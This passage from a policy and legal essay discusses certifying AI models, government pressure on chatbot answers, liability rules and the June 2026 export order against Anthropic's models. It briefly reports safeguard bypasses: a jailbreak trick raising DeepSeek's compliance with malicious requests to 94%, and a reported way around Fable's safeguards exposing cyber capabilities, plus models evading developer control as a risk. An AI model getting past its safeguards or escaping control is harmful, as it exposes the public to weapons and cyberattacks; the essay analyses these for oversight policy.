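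ICLE objected that if the FTC judged whether individual chatbot answers were accurate enough, it would have to decide the truth of potentially vast numbers of them. Its comments draw on the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, who gave four reasons in *On Liberty* (1859) for leaving opinions free. A silenced opinion may be true, or it may be mostly wrong but still contain part of the truth. If even a wholly true opinion goes unchallenged, people won't understand the reasons for it, and eventually they may repeat it as dogma without really believing it.

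The first two reasons count against certification only if the scheme keeps some answers from the public, either through a licence or by rewarding developers who train those answers out. The other two are harder to avoid. If people treat Larch's certificate as final, fewer researchers will test Larch again. Expiry dates help because someone then has to make the case for the model again.

Mill himself was willing to let the state certify scientific or professional knowledge, with public certificates for anyone who passed an examination. To stop the state from using the examinations to shape opinion, he wanted them confined to facts and "positive science". On disputed subjects, examiners could ask what people believed and why, but not which belief was true. The certificates would carry only the weight the public chose to give them, because he thought it too dangerous to let governments exclude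 people from a profession.

This comes close to voluntary certification under a narrow standard. Mill's objection to licences is less useful here because it concerned unqualified teachers, who are unlikely to cause harm on the scale of an epidemic. For poisons, he accepted compulsory warning labels and a register of buyers.

ICLE also relies on competition between chatbots. When Google's chatbot produced ideologically charged false outputs, public criticism led the company to revise it quickly. Users who dislike a chatbot's political answers can complain or switch, which is a good reason to keep officials from scoring those answers. But people can't protect themselves from an epidemic by switching chatbots, so competition is a poor argument against testing for help with pathogens. ICLE itself accepts that the FTC may act against concrete, material falsehoods in advertising. "Our model gave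 no usable help in 500 requests" is a concrete claim, and an agency that polices such claims needs a way to check whether they are true.

### What officials have done so far

Since December 2025, the federal government has required truthfulness from language models, but only for models it buys. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), memo M-26-04 from the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), carries out the presidential order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under new contracts, models must answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty, and be neutral between ideologies. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

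Any buyer wants accurate tools, and the memo doesn't regulate private AI or set general testing standards. But it has no test of truthfulness and no pass mark. Agencies may ask for the results of a vendor's own bias evaluations, for example on pairs of prompts about political topics. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that the memo leaves vendors to evaluate themselves, and writes that language models have no mechanism for determining facts. The second claim seems too strong for models that can search for and compare sources, but she is right that an agency would struggle to verify compliance.

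Hickok reports that a coalition including her own organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, complained to OMB about xAI's Grok. According to the coalition, Grok had claimed that a "white genocide" was under way in South Africa and had repeated Holocaust-denial talking points. As of March 2026, the administration was still expanding Grok's use. Because the rule has no published test, outsiders can't tell whether this reflects favouritism or an honest disagreement about Grok. The complainants were not neutral, and officials may have thought that newer versions had fixed the problem.

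CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek contained both a safety finding and a political one. One DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting past refusals, compared with 8% for the American reference models. DeepSeek's models also echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The Action Plan had called on CAISI to look for agreement with the party's talking points.

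The political score does give a buyer some useful information. Mattox and Krosse note in *When it Comes to AI, the Market for Truth Outperforms the Ministry* that Chinese rules require AI to conform to "socialist core values". They report that when DeepSeek was asked whether Russia had invaded Ukraine, it replied that a direct yes or no might not fit the official narrative. A tester can check whether an answer matches Beijing's published position without deciding whether the position is right. But CAISI needed its own answer to call the position inaccurate, and it was an agency of a rival government. It published no equivalent score for how often models repeat the American government's narratives. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in 2026, which covered only cyber capabilities, is a better example for a certifier to follow.

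The third case comes from Missouri, where Attorney General Andrew Bailey threatened in July 2025 to investigate OpenAI after ChatGPT ranked Donald Trump lowest among recent presidents on antisemitism, according to *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*, by the free-speech advocacy group FIRE. Bailey sent similar letters to Google, Meta and Microsoft. He treated the ranking as a possible misrepresentation to consumers and called it "objectively" wrong, citing the move of the US embassy to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords and Trump's Jewish relatives. Those are facts, but ranking presidents also requires judging how much each fact counts and what else to include.

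Bailey did not sue OpenAI. FIRE thinks his letter alone put considerable pressure on the company. That is plausible, but FIRE gives no evidence that OpenAI changed anything. It also points out that Bailey had represented Missouri in *Murthy v. Missouri*, where the state accused the Biden administration of pressing social media companies to remove posts about Covid. He recognized the danger of government pressure on speech when the other party held power, yet used his own office in a similar way.

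None of these officials needed a certification scheme. Bailey relied on ordinary consumer-protection law, and the memo relies on the government's power as a buyer. Rejecting certification would therefore leave most of the temptation in place, although a certificate that developers badly wanted would give officials one more thing to withhold.

### Findings that governments already make

Defenders of certification can answer that the state already decides questions of fact. Courts decide who lied, the FDA decides whether a drug works, and crash investigators decide why an aircraft came down. Forum AI, whose work includes testing models for political bias, cites American meatpacking before 1906 in *AI Companies Can't Grade Their Own Homework*. Shoppers couldn't judge the meat through a sealed can, so they couldn't punish bad packers by buying elsewhere. Congress responded with laws on labelling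 and inspection.

This shows that official fact-finding can be legitimate and useful, but not that officials can be trusted with every kind of fact. Forum AI wants independent certifiers, not necessarily public ones, to test models for political bias too, which it describes as a toxin that builds up over many conversations. But people agree that beef shouldn't contain rat, whereas they disagree about which answer on abortion is biased. If experts wrote the grading rules, people would instead disagree about which experts to choose.

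A better reply is that whether a model helps to build a weapon is a different kind of question from whether an opinion is true. A biologist who grades one of Larch's replies judges whether the method would work, which doesn't depend on the user's politics. An agency could also check that politics isn't affecting the grades by having two panels with opposing political views grade the same replies without seeing each other's scores. If the panels mostly agreed about pathogens but not about presidents, the agency could leave the results about presidents out of a certificate. This check can miss a bias that both panels share. For example, two American panels might agree about Chinese narratives for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

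Defenders also say that a finding need not silence anyone. If the government publishes a poor opinion of Larch, the developer can publish its own tests and critics can attack the method. That reply works for a voluntary scheme but not for licensing.

Even a voluntary finding may change what models say. Mattox and Krosse, who want private groups to rank AI models on free expression, credit FIRE's rankings of American colleges with raising the top scores from 64% in 2020 to nearly 80% in 2026. If they are right, a private group with no legal power over universities changed how they behave. A ranking by a government that also buys and investigates AI would probably have more effect, so officials who publish findings about models' political answers may also change those answers.

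### Persuasion, bias and misinformation

Some subjects mix a measurable harm with a contested opinion. A tester can count something in each, but the count means little until an official makes a further decision.

| Subject | What a tester can count | What the official must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | Replies that give usable help | How many are too many |
| Persuasion | People who change their minds after talking to the model | Which changes are harmful |
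| Political bias | Paired requests that the model treats differently | Which requests deserve the same treatment |
| Misinformation | Replies that contradict a reference answer | Whether the reference answer is right |

Even the first row includes a value judgment, but it is about how much risk to accept, not which opinions are sound. In the other rows, officials can hardly avoid taking sides on some questions. A model that talks people into getting vaccinated and one that talks them out of it may be equally persuasive. An agency could report only how far each moved people's opinions. If it certified only the first as safe, it would be endorsing a view about vaccines. That view may well be correct, but the agency should then defend it with evidence as health policy, not present it as a measurement of persuasion.

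Paired requests work best when the two requests are alike. If Larch writes a poem praising one party's candidate but refuses to write one for the other's, most people would call that biased. But if one party's claim about unemployment is accurate and the other's isn't, a truthful model must treat them differently. The two principles in the federal memo conflict in such cases, because an agency that scores neutrality by equal treatment will penalise truthful answers. The requirement to admit uncertainty helps only when the evidence is uncertain.

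Misinformation covers an even wider range. If a model gives voters the wrong date for an election, anyone can check the date and the harm is plain, so a certifier could reasonably test for that. At the other end are claims like "a tax cut will pay for itself", on which experts disagree and the answer has obvious political uses. Breyer saw that a political lie may do more harm than other lies, but that prosecuting it may also do more harm, because the prosecution could change an election. A cautious certifier would test only facts that anyone can look up in a record and leave the rest to public argument.

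### Safeguards against political misuse

The most useful safeguard is to keep the certified claim narrow. A law could list the harms that certification may cover, such as usable help with pathogens or attacks on computer networks, and require new legislation to add another. Under such a law, no agency could on its own have added a score for political narratives or a ranking of presidents. Legislators can be partisan too, but they would have to vote in public to extend the list.

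Published methods would let outsiders see how the graders decided. Some pathogen questions have to stay secret, but it's hard to think of a security reason to hide the reference answers in a test of political bias. Publication is a weaker safeguard when officials are open about the slant. The Action Plan asked for tests of Chinese talking points, and anyone could read the memo's principles. Publication is still much better than the secrecy around the federal testing framework.

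Using several evaluators makes it harder for one biased evaluator to determine the result, provided that the same official doesn't choose them all. California says it endorses no model, but one of its agencies still decides which evaluators to recognise. At least one evaluator could come from a list that the opposing party, a court or another government had approved. If the evaluators disagree, the certifier should publish the range of their results, because an average would hide the disagreement.

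Evaluators and agency staff also need a right to publish their disagreement alongside the finding. Members of the National Transportation Safety Board can attach dissenting statements to its accident reports. For AI evaluations, the right would have to override confidentiality clauses, like the one that allowed OpenAI to block some of METR's conclusions, except where publication would help an attacker. The right would cost very little, but it would not help much if everyone on the panel shared the same politics or if dissenters feared losing their next contract.

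Most political pressure will probably reach developers through private calls and letters, which none of these safeguards cover. FIRE has proposed a law, the SMART Act, that would make federal officials disclose their communications with chatbot companies and other online services about moderating content. A certification law could similarly require federal officials to disclose every contact about a pending certificate. Covering state officials like Bailey would require a similar state law.

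An automatic expiry date would also force each new government to defend the rules again. M-26-04 lapses in December 2027, but the director of OMB can extend it, so the limit is fairly weak. A stronger limit would make the standards behind a certificate lapse unless the legislature voted to renew them.

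## The legal effect of a finding and how it is challenged

Suppose Larch is certified and someone then uses the model to start an outbreak. The victims sue the developer, which produces the certificate in its defence. Depending on the statute, the certificate might end the case, count as one piece of evidence, or be inadmissible. A finding that a model is dangerous can take effect much faster. In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models the same day.

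### From immunity to evidence in California

The original March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have made certification an affirmative defence to claims for injury or property damage caused by an AI model that was certified at the time. An affirmative defence defeats a claim even if the claimant proves that the defendant was careless, but this one would not have covered intentional misconduct. The Attorney General would have designated private bodies, the forerunners of independent verification organizations (IVOs), to certify AI models and applications.

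The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis of that version, called this "near total immunity" and noted that it protected everyone who used the model, not just its developer. In the committee's example, a company buys certified driving software, notices serious safety problems, and sends its cars out anyway. A car kills a pedestrian, and the family can't recover damages from either the company or the developer. The company would also have a reason not to look for problems, because its conduct would be harder to call intentional if it didn't know about them.

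Supporters reasonably argued that a voluntary scheme has to offer developers an incentive, and that protection from lawsuits is a valuable one. The law firm Pillsbury told clients that certification could become a "strategic asset". The committee replied that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of an incentive. It also worried that competing certifiers would lower their standards to attract clients. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

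The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that a company with a good certificate doesn't need immunity, because courts already let it argue that it met demanding standards. Immunity would therefore matter mainly where the standards were poor. These lawyers have a financial interest in such lawsuits, but the argument seems right, and the statistics of testing support it. A model with twice the harm rate that S allows has a 37% chance of giving no usable help in 500 requests. Immunity would turn that lucky result into a complete defence, and victims would bear the losses caused by a model that a weak test had missed.

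The bill's author, Senator McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, which contrary evidence could overcome if the court accepted it. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) shows that by May the bill presumed only that a certified developer had exercised reasonable care. Someone who sues for negligence has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway, so this presumption would probably have changed few cases. The California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) describes another rewrite in January 2026, which centred the bill on a state commission that was also later dropped.

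According to the signed text on GovBuddy, the fact that someone has performed an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The provision doesn't require a favourable result, so claimants as well as defendants could use the audit. If an IVO had warned Larch's developer about its filters and the developer had released Larch anyway, the audit would help the victims. Under the law, failing to meet one of these standards doesn't by itself make anyone liable.

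This is close to what courts would have done without SB 813. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care, so following common practice was evidence of care but not conclusive evidence.

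However, developers now have less reason to volunteer for an audit. A coalition of advocacy groups that opposed the 2025 bill argued that legislators should simply require AI developers to accept regulation, as they do for other dangerous products. Illinois has since made audits compulsory for the largest developers. That seems fairer than encouraging audits by taking away injured people's claims.

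### When federal approval bars a lawsuit

Congress can go further than a state, because a federal law can override state law, including the right to sue. The Supreme Court reached opposite results in two cases about FDA-approved products.

Charles Riegel sued Medtronic under New York law after its balloon catheter burst in his artery during an operation. The FDA had approved the catheter through its most demanding process for medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled against Riegel eight to one, because federal law forbids states to impose requirements on devices "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A jury that found the approved design defective would in effect be imposing such a requirement.

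In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), Diana Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it enter an artery. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but a Vermont jury found its warning inadequate, and the Court upheld the verdict six to three. The law on drugs had no clause like the one for devices. Wyeth, the manufacturer, also could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission, so it could have obeyed both federal and state law.

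The wording of an AI statute would therefore matter more than the quality of the tests. If Congress created a certificate for Larch and said nothing about lawsuits, *Wyeth* suggests that victims could still sue, since the developer could have added better filters at any time. The developer would have a better argument against these suits if the scheme forbade changes to a certified model. That is another reason to let a certificate remain valid when a developer tightens a safeguard.

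Congress should also match the protection to the depth of the review. The *Riegel* opinion noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application under the demanding process, compared with about 20 hours under another route, where the main question is whether a device is equivalent to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had let patients sue over a device cleared through that shorter route. Even *Riegel* allows claims that a manufacturer broke the federal requirements. Under the same rule, a certificate would not protect Larch's developer if it had sold a version with weaker filters than the certified one.

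At least one leading developer says it doesn't want compliance to be a defence against liability. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal safety rules that would keep companies liable for harm even if they complied, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

### Official reports as evidence

A certificate that doesn't end a lawsuit may still influence the jury, if the judge admits it as evidence. Courts usually exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its content is true, because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. Rule 803(8) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for public records, which in civil cases include factual findings from a legally authorised investigation. The opponent can have a report excluded by showing that its sources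 or other circumstances make it untrustworthy.

The Supreme Court read the exception broadly in *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988). A Navy training plane had crashed, killing both people on board. Their spouses blamed the aircraft, but a Navy investigator had concluded that pilot error was the most probable cause. The Court held that the exception covers an investigator's opinions and conclusions as well as facts, if they are based on a factual investigation and are sufficiently trustworthy. To assess trustworthiness, judges consider how promptly the investigators worked, how skilled they were, whether they held a hearing, and whether they had a motive to reach a particular result.

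Under this rule, a federal judge would probably admit an agency's finding that Larch gave no usable help in 500 replies. The judge would be less likely to admit a statement that the developer had "taken reasonable care", because many courts treat that as a legal conclusion for the jury. Some courts have excluded interim reports because the agency had not yet adopted their findings. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 could face the same objection, since the two institutes called it preliminary.

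An IVO's report is harder to admit because an IVO isn't a public office. The developer would normally have to call the evaluator as an expert witness, which lets the victims' lawyers ask who paid for the evaluation and which tests failed. Many claims under SB 813 would also go to California state courts. The state's hearsay exception for public records covers records of an "act, condition, or event" and admits official conclusions less readily than the federal exception does.

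Congress can also keep a report out of court. A federal statute bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, so that investigators can concentrate on preventing the next crash rather than on who should pay. A similar rule might make developers more willing to cooperate with an AI testing agency. But victims would lose what could be the only independent evidence about the model, since they couldn't easily test the version that harmed them. A better rule would admit the test record but exclude the agency's opinion about fault.

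### Suing the government over a wrong certificate

If Larch's certificate was wrong, the victims may want to sue the agency that issued it. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but it exempts decisions that involve discretion, even if officials used that discretion badly.

*United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) concerned a Boeing 707 that caught fire in flight in 1973. The fire apparently started in a lavatory waste bin, and most of the people on board died. The claimants said federal inspectors had negligently certified the aircraft, because the bin did not meet the rule on containing fires. The inspectors had only spot-checked Boeing's work and may never have looked at the bin. The Court ruled unanimously for the government, holding that officials may decide how thoroughly to check a manufacturer and how to spend limited resources.

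By contrast, the Court let the suit in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) proceed. Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he caught polio from an oral vaccine, and his parents alleged that officials had licensed it without first receiving test data that the rules required. The Court, again unanimous, reasoned that officials have no discretion to ignore a specific duty.

A federal AI certifier would therefore face little risk of liability if the law required only "appropriate testing". But if the law required results from at least 3,000 independent requests before certification, and officials certified Larch on 500, the victims might have a case. This gives agencies an unfortunate reason to keep their rules vague. Congress could set precise rules and either limit damages or pay victims from a fund, as it has done for vaccine injuries since the 1980s. However, a fund of that size could not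 cover an epidemic.

The Act also excludes claims based on misrepresentation, which is an obstacle for customers who lose money because they believed a certificate. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Court held that this exclusion barred the claim of a couple who had overpaid for a house after relying on a careless federal appraisal. California similarly protects its public bodies from most lawsuits over discretionary licensing decisions, so suing the state for designating a bad IVO would be difficult too.

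People who think a certificate is wrong could instead ask a court to cancel it before anyone gets hurt, but federal courts hear only plaintiffs with a concrete injury of their own. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed the abortion drug mifepristone challenged the FDA's decisions to make it easier to obtain. The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the case because the doctors neither took nor prescribed the drug and couldn't show that the decisions would injure them. A biologist who believes Larch is dangerous would have the same difficulty. A certification law could let such critics petition the agency to reopen a certificate and require the agency to give a reasoned reply by a deadline.

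### The order against Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter to Anthropic. Such a letter tells one company that it needs an export licence for certain transactions. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter covered the company's Fable and Mythos models and applied to access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

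According to public reports cited by Mayer Brown, another American company had warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. The technique reportedly gave access to the models' full cyber capabilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the government did not publish the letter, its reasons or its legal basis at the time. The Cato Institute complained that the administration had in effect forced major models to shut down "without any public explanation".

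Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. A week after the order, the law professor Gillian Hadfield wrote in the Washington Examiner (*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, 2026) that there was "no neutral way to settle it". She helped develop the IVO model and was arguing for a bill that would adopt it, but she was right that there was no procedure. CAISI could easily have tested whether other models shared the weaknesses by trying the technique on Fable 5 and on rival models, then publishing the success rates without describing the technique. If the rates had been similar, an order against Anthropic alone would have been hard to justify.

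Just Security reported speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, because the Department of War had designated it a supply-chain risk in February. The secrecy made this suspicion impossible to check, whether or not the officials acted in good faith.

On 26 June, a second letter exempted some "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but exempted no one for Fable 5. Anthropic added a classifier to screen for dangerous use, and the government tested the result. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and users regained access on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

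The outcome suggests that officials were willing to respond to new evidence. But Anthropic could not have known in advance what evidence would be enough, because there was no public standard. Commerce's withdrawal of the controls was also not a certification that Fable 5 was safe, just as a prosecutor's decision to drop a charge is not a finding of innocence.

### Why courts could do little about it

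If an ordinary agency refused Larch a certificate, the developer could usually challenge the decision under the Administrative Procedure Act. The judge would ask whether the agency had stayed within its powers and explained its decision in a way that fits the evidence. The judge wouldn't normally repeat the tests or make a new decision about whether Larch meets S. If the developer won, the case would usually go back to the agency, which could refuse again if it gave better reasons.

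The Act covers only final decisions with legal consequences, so courts may not review a published bad result, no matter how much business the developer loses because of it. In *Industrial Safety Equipment Association v. EPA* (1988), two federal agencies had published a guide that recommended only the most protective respirators for work with asbestos. Manufacturers of other approved respirators said this ruined their market. The appeals court in Washington refused to review the guide because the manufacturers' respirators remained legally approved.

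The order against Fable 5 had legal consequences, but Congress had removed most of the usual remedies. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment and judicial review. Commerce can therefore act without first publishing its reasons, and a company can't ask a court to overturn the decision merely because it was unreasonable. The usual justification is that foreign policy and military threats require speed and secrecy, as well as intelligence that judges don't have.

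A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers under the statute. Mayer Brown's account suggests that such an argument was available here:

- The letter relied on a power over emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. No one had previously used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.
- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
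- In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that using software remotely is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have that power.

These cases are hard to win because the challenger must show that officials violated a clear and mandatory limit on their power. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the appeals court in Washington ruled against a Chinese textile company that had been put on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labour, because the company had not met this test. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared this type of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football. Commerce's departure from its own earlier opinions might well not be enough for a challenge to succeed.

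Constitutional claims are more promising. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the President had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind-farm projects it had bought near a Navy training site in Oregon, citing national security. The statute barred courts from reviewing his decision, but the same appeals court held that the company was still entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. Anthropic could have made a similar demand, though a court might have let the government act first and disclose the evidence later because of the alleged urgency.

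One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued over the order in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. The government could argue that a judge had nothing left to stop because the order had been withdrawn. An order that lasts less than three weeks can therefore do serious damage and end before any court decides whether it was lawful.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress that would require the government to get a court order before blocking a model's release or use. Politico published the draft on 16 October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon,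 a cyberattack, or a model that evades its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek the order, from a federal judge in Washington, D.C.

The draft would put Commerce in a much weaker position than it had in June. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes a provision requiring the court to decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whose comments appear in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi), says Commerce would have to explain why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. He objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would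 presumably consider that anyway, since Commerce would first have to prove a risk of catastrophe.

If a federal statute doesn't set a standard of proof, civil courts normally apply the preponderance standard. But what Commerce has to prove depends on the meaning of "risk". It might have to prove that Larch will probably cause a catastrophe within weeks, or only that there is a 5% chance that it will. Commerce might be able to prove the second claim even if it couldn't prove the first.

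The difference matters because suspension can be worthwhile even when the probability of danger is fairly low. Suppose wrongly suspending a model costs $200 million and failing to suspend a dangerous one costs $2 billion. Under the formula legal theorists use for courts, suspension is the cheaper choice once the probability of danger exceeds 9% (200 divided by 2,200). A judge who required a probability above 50% would refuse many worthwhile orders. The bill should therefore specify how probable the harm must be, as well as how large.

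Even then, tests alone would rarely prove that a catastrophe is imminent. A tester can count Larch's helpful replies about pathogens, but imminence also depends on whether someone is trying to build a weapon and has the skill and materials, so Commerce would need intelligence about attackers, some of it secret. Commerce would have an easier case against a model that was already breaking into computers.

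Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the proposal in a statement that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He compared the proposal to the emergency procedure for dangerous workplaces, in which the Labor Department asks a federal court to intervene. He accepted that the standard must not be "so high that the power never gets used", and said the bill would not replace export controls.

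That last assurance may leave a large gap in the bill. According to CNA, the draft would bar every agency except Commerce from suspending a model, but Commerce sent the letter about Fable 5. If the bill left its export powers unchanged, Commerce could either try to persuade a sceptical judge or send another letter that judges can barely review. In an emergency it would probably send the letter. To prevent a repeat of June, the bill would have to require similar court review when Commerce uses export controls to take a model off the American market.

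The company has an obvious interest in limiting this power because it lost access to its own best models for nearly three weeks. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a Punchbowl report that Anthropic had objected to giving Commerce an ongoing power to seek injunctions, and that this and another disagreement had held up a Senate bill. Thezvi thinks the draft puts the company's business ahead of safety. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill from July, but thinks even someone who takes safety seriously might limit emergency powers if they didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. The secrecy around Fable 5 gives that concern some support, even when a company with an interest in the outcome raises it.

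The limits on states are harder to justify, because they wouldn't protect anyone from an abusive federal official. Hashim reports that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Eight states were already asking a court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. Calvin thinks the bill would probably make such orders harder to get. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state law.

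Thezvi would let officials take a model down first and argue the case quickly in court afterwards. Aviation law already works this way in emergencies. The FAA can suspend an airline's or pilot's certificate immediately, and the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether the emergency exists. The board must answer within five days and decide the whole case within 60. A comparable rule for AI could let Commerce suspend a model for a few days, require the department to give the developer its evidence, and end the suspension automatically unless a judge extended it. This would also come closer to meeting *Freedman v. Maryland*, which requires prompt court review of restraints on speech.

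Such a procedure would work best with a trigger that testers can measure. Amodei's proposal of 30 November partly provides one. InfoCom reports that it would let the government block a model's training or deployment if the model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Government agencies or licensed evaluators would do the testing, and states could set stricter rules. An agency can test capabilities and safeguards before anyone plans an attack, but the law would still have to define a "matching" improvement.

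The October draft was still an early, private document on 5 November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the midterm elections have since given Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats will probably try to regulate AI, perhaps with some Republican help, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), but President Trump has resisted anything that could slow the industry. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.
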